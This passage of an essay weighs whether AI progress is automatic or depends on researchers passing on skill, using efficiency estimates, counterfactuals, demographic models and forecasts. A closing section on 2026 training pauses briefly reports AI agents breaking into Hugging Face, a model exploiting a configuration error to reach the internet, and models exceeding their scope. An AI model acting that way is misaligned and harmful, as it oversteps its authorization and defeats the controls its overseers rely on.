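Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a system needs to reach the same performance. In a 2013 review cited in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Katja Grace looked at chess, Go and several kinds of mathematical problem, and found that gains from better algorithms were about 50–100% as large as gains from better hardware. She thought these figures were optimistic, because people tend to measure the fields where progress is fast. For image recognition, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

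Estimates for recent language models vary widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is how much extra compute helps and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family differ in compute but use the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

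The range around this figure runs from one, meaning no progress, to 50. Most of the uncertainty is in *k*, since one Llama family implies a factor of four and another implies 20. The same study found that the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, of which 0.1 to 0.5 would have come from better methods with no extra compute. Better methods could therefore account for about a fifth to nine-tenths of the progress.

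*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributed 80–90% of the performance of the leading models to the amount of compute. Over that period, improvements shared across the industry made training 7.5 times as efficient, while the compute behind the best model rose nearly 5,000-fold. But the paper treats Llama 2 as the best model from the first year, although GPT-4 was already out, was more capable and had used much more compute. Starting from GPT-4 would show considerably less growth in compute. Methods also mattered more for smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fairly low score fell 50-fold.

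Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which ideas made language models more efficient. An earlier study had estimated that the models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small networks with and without the main innovations of the period, and found that together they made training only about eight times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a nearly 22-fold gain, so the benefits of the innovations partly overlapped.

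They found that the scale of training explained much of the difference. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network that Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997, grew with the amount of compute, from eightfold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extended to the compute budgets of 2023, their results imply a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Measured in logarithms, 88% of this gain came from two changes: the move to Transformers, and the discovery in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

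Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds this plausible but warns that it extrapolates results across about five orders of magnitude in compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes too far in calling the evidence that past progress favoured large scales conclusive. But it illustrates the idea with a useful extreme case, in which better algorithms improve a system only when there is enough compute to use them. In that case, progress can't be divided into a share from compute and a share from ideas, because more of one does nothing without more of the other.

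Gundlach and colleagues also cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, making up for a 3,360-fold loss of efficiency takes a little under six years, and a 22,000-fold loss takes about seven. If everyone had kept using the methods of 2012, they might have reached the abilities of 2023 around 2030. This is probably too optimistic, since companies might not have spent so much on compute without the early successes that better methods made possible, and LSTMs are hard to train on many chips at once. The estimate therefore suggests that 11 years of advances in method were worth at least six or seven years of growth in compute.

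Some of what these studies call algorithmic progress is better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment from September 2026 that combined the model designs published in each year from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collections. At small scale, the newer text made training 12 times as efficient, while the newer designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The designs may matter more in large models, where much of the research went into stopping training from breaking down. Still, the result suggests that progress depended on text as well as on chips and algorithms. Training GPT-4 required trillions of words that people had written, kept and put into digital form.

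Epoch AI reviews estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess is tenfold, with a range of two to 50. Estimates that agree may still not support one another. Three well-known figures imply that costs halve every six to eight months, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that two of them measure the cost of training a model and the third measures the cost of running one.

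### If the groups had dispersed in 2000

If the groups around Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Schmidhuber had lost their funding in 2000 and their members had all taken up other work, their papers would still have been in libraries. Gamers would still have bought graphics cards, and Li would still have published ImageNet in 2009.

The automatic view predicts a short delay, perhaps one to three years. Anyone who entered the ImageNet competition could have read about neural networks in a textbook and bought the graphics cards for $1,000. Even a clumsy attempt that used ten times as much compute would have needed only about $10,000 worth of cards, although it's harder to write software for 20 cards than for two. The public ranking also gave competitors a reason to try anything that might work, and would have made a success impossible to overlook. Biologists had no such ranking in 1865, when they ignored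 Mendel's work.

The dependence view predicts a longer delay, because it is hard to find people outside the groups that dispersed in this scenario who were likely to build a network like AlexNet. Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory trained similar networks on GPUs and won a competition to recognise traffic signs in 2011, but in this scenario they have dispersed too. A Microsoft team had trained a similar network on a GPU in 2006, and one of its members, Patrice Simard, had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs. Most specialists in computer vision were still improving features they designed by hand. Some of the techniques that helped AlexNet, such as randomly switching off units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them, came from Hinton's group only shortly before the 2012 ImageNet competition.

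Events after 2012 show how fast the skill could spread. Matthew Zeiler, who won the 2013 competition, had studied with Hinton as an undergraduate. Google bought the company that Hinton and his two students had set up, reportedly for $44 million, even though they had published their method, which suggests that Google valued their tacit knowledge. But in 2014 an Oxford group that had entered the 2012 competition with a rival method came second with a neural network. Capable outsiders therefore needed about two years to catch up when they had a paper to follow and proof that the method worked. They would presumably have needed longer without either.

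The delay depends on how likely it was each year that somebody would succeed. If that chance stayed the same from 2012 onwards, the results would be:

| Chance of success each year | Average wait | Chance of no success within 5 years | Chance of no success within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | 3% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 4 years | 24% | 6% |
| 10% | 10 years | 59% | 35% |

Clancy considers it plausible that an important idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year. The chance was probably higher for neural networks, because nobody would have had to rediscover them from scratch, and it would have risen as graphics cards got cheaper. Hinton and the others could also have come back once they saw what the cards could do. A delay of two to five years therefore seems most likely, which would put AlexNet between 2014 and 2017. But nobody can measure the yearly chance, so a ten-year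 delay can't be ruled out.

Research on neural networks fell to a minimum after 1969 and took about 17 years to recover. This is the closest thing to a real test of whether progress depends on ideas being preserved. The delay fits the view that it does, but computers were so slow in the 1970s that even a thriving field might have achieved little. By 2012 they were fast enough that a similar gap would have been much less likely to last.

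If AlexNet had come later, GPT-4 would probably have been delayed too, but by less. Researchers who started in 2017 would have had much better gaming cards than Krizhevsky did, and could have made up some of the lost time. They couldn't easily have made up all of it, because Nvidia didn't start designing chips specifically for neural networks, and companies didn't start buying them by the thousand, until AlexNet had shown that neural networks were worth the money.

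## What each view predicts about future AI advances

Stating in advance what each view predicts about future AI advances makes it harder to explain away the results afterwards. Such predictions are useful because nobody can rerun history from 2000 with the neural-network groups broken up to see when AlexNet would have arrived.

| Question | If progress is automatic | If progress depends on transmission |
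|---|---|---|
| What best predicts the date of an advance? | Compute and investment | Also who is working on it and what they can learn from others |
| How far apart do rivals finish? | A few months, even if they keep secrets | Further apart, the better they keep their secrets |
| How much delay does a pause cause? | At most its own length | Possibly much more, if teams break up |
| What if research effort falls everywhere? | The same advances come somewhat later | Some come very late or never |

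On the automatic view, a pause can delay progress by less than its own length. Chipmakers keep producing chips while a laboratory isn't training, so the laboratory can restart with more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the total computing power of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or 1.8-fold in six months. If a laboratory pauses for six months just before a four-month training run, and its own computing power grows at that rate, the run will take about 2.2 months. The model will then be 4.2 months late instead of six.

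The dependence view also predicts a loss of skill that grows with the length of the pause. Lockheed's aircraft factory seems to have lost about 4% of its experience a month. At that rate, a research team that stopped work would lose 1.5% of its skill in 11 days, 22% in six months and 62% in two years. AI researchers may forget faster or slower than aircraft workers, but the two views make almost the same prediction about a short pause and differ about a long one, in which people take other jobs.

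An interruption at one company is also a poor test, because its rivals would carry on under either view. Interruptions that reduce research everywhere are much more informative but also much rarer.

### If research effort shrinks

A falling world population could eventually reduce research everywhere. Suppose research effort shrinks by 1% a year, and measure the difficulty of an advance by how many years it would take at today's level of effort. The effort that people put in over the next *t* years is then

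total effort = 100 × (1 − e^(−0.01*t*))

This gets closer and closer to 100 but never reaches it, so all future research adds up to 100 years of today's:

| Years of today's effort needed | Wait if effort grows 1% a year | If effort stays constant | If effort shrinks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26 years | 30 years | 36 years |
| 60 | 47 years | 60 years | 92 years |
| 90 | 64 years | 90 years | 230 years |
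| 120 | 79 years | 120 years | never |

The decline in effort hardly affects easy advances but can prevent hard ones. The "never" result holds only if the decline continues forever. If effort stopped shrinking after 50 years, the hardest advance in the table would come after about 183 years.

Nobody forgets anything in this example, so progress can end even if every idea is preserved. A defender of the automatic view could fairly say that researchers are a prerequisite like any other, and that it still doesn't matter who they are. But then the timing of advances depends on how many children people have, which we couldn't predict from compute or investment.

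In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Charles Jones (2022) makes a similar calculation for the whole economy. In his simplest model, as in Kremer's, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to population. If population falls by 1% a year and income per person now grows by 1% a year, all future growth adds up to 100 years' worth at today's rate, and income levels off at *e* (about 2.7) times its current level. In a version where ideas get harder to find, which Jones fits to earlier research, income ends up only 60–90% higher. He calls this the "Empty Planet" result, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

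In his model, a society that adopts the best fertility policy early enough can keep growing forever, but if it waits too long, even the best policy leaves it on the path to an empty planet.

Women in most rich countries have too few children to keep the population constant. In the United Nations figures Jones used, the average was 1.8 children per woman in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.4 in Japan. The economics writer James Pethokoukis quotes Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think births worldwide have probably fallen below replacement for the first time in history, so there are no past cases to check the models against.

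Research effort needn't fall as soon as population does, though. About 20 million people work in research and development, or roughly one person in 400. If that share rose by 1% a year, it would offset a 1% annual fall in population, and it would take about 230 years to reach one in 40. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* mentions another source of researchers, which is the talented people the world has missed in China and India and the women kept from inventing by barriers. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, expects living standards to rise more slowly as potential innovators become scarcer, but sees "no reason to panic".

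### Hanson's deadline

Robin Hanson is more pessimistic. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that innovation depends on the size of the economy, so a shrinking economy would bring it to a halt. A reader objected that fewer people would innovate more slowly but wouldn't stop. The reader is right that some innovation would continue each year, but Hanson is right about the total, which stays finite if the decline never ends.

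He also expects innovation to stay slow after the decline ends. If the economy began to grow again, innovation wouldn't return to its old rate until the economy had regained its old size, and it might take longer if people had lost the habit of innovating. Meanwhile, people would keep patching, or would abandon, complicated systems that they would once have replaced.

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson estimates how much innovation is left. He assumes that the world economy keeps doubling every *D* years until it peaks in about 30 years, and then halves every *H* years. The whole period of decline produces as much innovation as a growing economy would have produced in

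*D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*) years

With a doubling time of about 24 years and a halving time of 60, this comes to 43 years. Adding the 30 years before the peak gives a total of about 73 years' worth of innovation at the rates we are used to. The total would be 58 years with a halving time of 30 years, and 92 with a halving time of 120.

The answer doesn't depend much on the halving time, but it assumes a fixed link between innovation and the size of the economy. Hanson defends this assumption by saying that governments and firms have long tried to promote innovation without much success. Another of his readers replied that with much better institutions, a world with a tenth as many people might innovate more than ours does. The Industrial Revolution gives this reply some support, since it began in Britain even though China had more people.

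Hanson's one way out is for people to build cheap enough human-level AI before the decline has gone far, so that machines can replace the missing workers and innovation can continue. He therefore treats the decline as a deadline for AI, one he thinks will be "quite a challenge" to meet, and adds that policies to slow AI down make it harder. This is an unusual argument against a pause, because it implies that a short delay could become a very long one. But it matters only if human-level AI is still many decades away, and a pause of a year or two would use up little of the time he estimates is left.

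### If AI does the research

In the shrinking-effort example, the advance never comes without AI. Suppose AI systems do work equal to 1% of today's human research effort, and this grows by 5% a year while human effort keeps shrinking. The advance then takes a little over 110 years. If the AI contribution grows by 50% a year, it takes about 20 years.

AI systems that do AI research could improve themselves, because better AI could make research more productive, which could then produce even better AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that neither step is automatic. A model that is better at most tasks may be no better at the ones that hold research back, and more research may not yield a better model. Even when both steps happen, each improvement can be too small for progress to keep accelerating.

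Tom Cunningham and colleagues try to measure its strength in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether progress would accelerate if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many tests into one number, and the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, so 1% more effort seems to produce 1% more efficiency.
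2. An extra 1% of efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 0.065 points.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 0.065 points must add at least 1% to research effort, which is about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the real figure has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to further gains of about 0.6%, then 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. The loop speeds up progress, but because each gain is smaller than the last, progress doesn't keep accelerating. They also think the figure has been rising, so it may cross the threshold soon.

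This result is sensitive to the assumed growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but one of the estimates they cite is tenfold. Using that estimate in the first step lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% is already enough. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. They call the calibration very rough, and it probably can't show which side of the threshold we are on.

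The laboratories' own figures are more dramatic but harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its document on the model Claude Mythos Preview gives a self-reported productivity gain of about 4x. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

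None of these figures measures discoveries. People can merge more code because AI writes longer programs, and they are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help. OpenAI's figure measures the company's spending on AI researchers rather than their output. Both companies also benefit if investors believe their models are speeding up research.

Evidence about results is more mixed. In *Import AI 470*, Clark summarises a METR note on whether discovery has sped up in three fields. People reported software vulnerabilities much faster in 2026 than in 2025. In mathematics, some well-known problems were solved and researchers in some areas submitted twice as many papers, but the effect on important work was hard to judge. On seven optimisation problems related to AI research, including image classification, data compression and training a small language model, METR found no measurable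 acceleration. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has little reason to play down what AI can do. He suspects that models improve suddenly once they pass some threshold at a skill, as they seem to have done in coding. METR's note covers only public problems, and most of the relevant research now happens in private.

Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the models weren't yet good enough to automate the work. Epoch tested newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two that led Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

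Part of the difficulty is that research consists of several kinds of work. Suppose two steps of training each use half the compute, and AI researchers find a way to make one of them use almost no compute. Training becomes almost twice as efficient, and then progress stops until somebody improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Experiments may be the hardest part of research to speed up, since about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to them and other work outside final training runs. A thousand AI researchers who must wait for the same chips may achieve little more than a hundred would.

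### Knowledge in model weights

AI could also change how people preserve knowledge. A trained model's weights resemble tacit knowledge because nobody has written the knowledge down in a form people can read, but they also resemble codified knowledge because anyone with the file can copy them exactly. A furnace master in Sheffield could train a few apprentices over several years, while a company can start a thousand copies of a model in minutes.

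If the makers of Fogbank had been AI models, their successors could have run them again. But models have mostly learned from what people wrote down, so they may lack skills that nobody recorded. A model trained on the Fogbank records wouldn't have learned about the impurity.

Clark describes a system called Hawkeye that shows how much models can still gain from what human experts have written down. It helps AI agents write programs that run efficiently on particular chips. Each entry in its library pairs a short program by a human expert with a measurement that shows whether the program uses the chip properly. For one kind of calculation, agents with this library matched expert-written code on an AMD chip and wrote code about 22% faster than the experts' on an Nvidia chip.

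A model's weights are less likely to be lost when many people hold copies. Once a company releases the weights, people keep them on thousands of computers in many countries, so the model is very unlikely to disappear. The weights of ChatGPT's best models exist only where OpenAI chooses to keep them. A bankruptcy, a fire or a decision to save storage could destroy every copy at once, much as Henry VIII destroyed ten copies of a text by closing ten abbeys.

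Having the weights isn't enough to make a better model. People also need the training data, the software and the judgement to run an enormous training run, and that judgement may be as hard to write down as that of weapons designers. If everyone who understood training retired, the remaining models would be something like a dead tradition, useful but hard to improve. Models that can train their own successors would solve this problem, but the research figures leave it uncertain whether models can do this.

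Model weights therefore make skills more likely to persist. If AI progress does become automatic, it will be partly because people found a very good way to preserve and copy skill.

### Fast and slow forecasts

Forecasts of fast AI progress usually extend a trend. In March 2025 METR estimated that the best model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, and that the length of task models could complete at that rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued, models would reach tasks that take a month of work (about 167 hours, or 7.4 doublings from one hour) in the middle of 2029. By May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time closer to four months, using a stricter version of the measure, which would move the date up to the second half of 2027.

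Such a forecast assumes that people will keep finding new ideas at the same rate. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which should add about ten points a year to the ECI, while threefold algorithmic progress adds about seven. If people stopped finding better methods, models would still improve at about 60% of the old rate for as long as companies kept buying more chips. This estimate is probably too high, because the Transformer showed that people need the right methods to make good use of more compute.

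Slower forecasts often come from surveys. In late 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave an even chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. Because the estimate moved 13 years in one year, it is a poor guide to exact dates. Respondents were also told to assume that no major disruption interrupts science. Like the trend, the survey therefore does not account for the losses that proponents of the dependence view warn about.

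Hanson expects slow progress because he thinks innovation consists mostly of many small steps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says nobody knows how much research human-level AI still requires, which he considers a good reason to doubt it is only five years away. On this view, ideas are plentiful but small, and the number still needed could be very large. Trend forecasters can reply that they don't need to know how many ideas are still needed, because the trend has already continued through many small steps.

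In Roots of Progress (2024), Jason Crawford guesses that the transition to AI will take decades, because earlier technologies spread slowly. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, but factories didn't use steam widely for more than 50 years, and farmers still ploughed with horses two centuries later. Factories also took about 50 years to benefit fully from electric motors, since owners had to redesign the buildings around them. Crawford's forecast is about when AI will change the economy, so it could be right even if researchers build human-level AI very soon.

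Part of its evidence has dated quickly. In 2024 Crawford wrote that AI had little memory or ability to plan. By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Fable 5.2 had coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and produced a working operating system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. This would have surprised many people in 2024, but it is the company's own demonstration, and Epoch's tests suggest that such feats don't yet make a model a reliable colleague.

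### Rivals, secrets and open weights

Recent releases fit the automatic view's prediction about rivals. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI when it was released in September 2026, compared to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. At a rate of about 17 points a year, a two-point gap is around six weeks of progress. By late October, Mantell and Stewart ranked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 joint first, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon just behind.

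The usual estimate is that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by about four months in general ability. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the gap in cybersecurity is six to seven months.

These gaps are small even though the laboratories publish much less than they used to. Google described the Transformer in full in 2017. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design, training data and compute. If secrecy slowed rivals as much as the dependence view suggests, the gaps should have widened.

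The best single test is probably o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI hid most of the reasoning and the method. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many benchmarks, and published its method. Someone who knew only that o1 existed could evidently work out how to build something like it.

This is good evidence that rivals catch up quickly, but weaker evidence that they would have found the same ideas alone. DeepSeek knew from o1 that the approach worked, which was a large part of the discovery. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. Knowledge also spreads when researchers change jobs. All eight people who wrote the Transformer paper had left Google by 2023, and researchers often move between the leading laboratories, taking their tacit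 knowledge with them.

The laboratories are therefore more like Hall and Héroult, who had learned from the same chemists, than like the Aztecs and the Spanish. Their secrecy is also much weaker than the wartime secrecy orders on patents. A small gap between laboratories could mean that ideas come easily to anyone with enough chips, or that the laboratories are bad at keeping secrets. Testing which explanation is right would require a laboratory that had no contact with the others and couldn't study their models, and no laboratory near the frontier seems to meet those conditions.

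### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, cited this incident and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It began to release Astra on 3 September.

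OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted systems and fixed the weaknesses they found. It also cut off the models' internet access during training.

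One of those weaknesses was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February. Nobody knew at the time that the bug was a security risk, and Brotli's developers didn't release a new version, so its users went on running the flawed one for months after the fix became public.

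It is harder to say whether OpenAI recovered the lost time. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) says people had expected GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI held it back in late September and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying GPT-6.1 wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total.

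So the delay could have been shorter or longer than the pauses. Much of it came from problems with the model that OpenAI might have had to fix anyway. GPT-6.2 is also presumably better than GPT-6.1 would have been, in which case OpenAI made up some of the lost time.

By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). It also beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points, although nine of the 122 tasks didn't count towards Fable's score. OpenAI's model compares less well on an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, where Fable 5.2 scored 65 and took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its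 Head Gets Dumb* adds that the leading models tie at 62 if Fable runs at a cheaper setting.

OpenAI is therefore about level with its rivals, as it was before the pauses. But according to the same review, GPT-6.2 often does more than users asked for. This resembles the fault that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1, so OpenAI may have caught up before fixing that fault.

Anthropic said in August that it had halted some outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. It isn't clear when all of that work resumed. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and Hindustan Times reports that it scored 69.9% on a difficult coding test, against 56.3% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic evidently remained among the leading AI developers despite the pause, though nobody outside the company knows whether Fable 5.2 would have come out in October without it.

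Leadership changed hands several times that autumn, and AI as a whole kept advancing while OpenAI wasn't training. This fits Barnett and colleagues' claim that barriers "only delay the inevitable". But the dependence view predicts nearly the same result for a pause this short, because OpenAI's staff kept their jobs and worked on related problems, the company kept its weights and code, and its rivals could keep working.

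Properly testing the dependence view would require all the leading laboratories to pause for perhaps two years or more, long enough for researchers to find other work. If the laboratories returned to their old pace within a few months of restarting, that would be strong evidence against the view.
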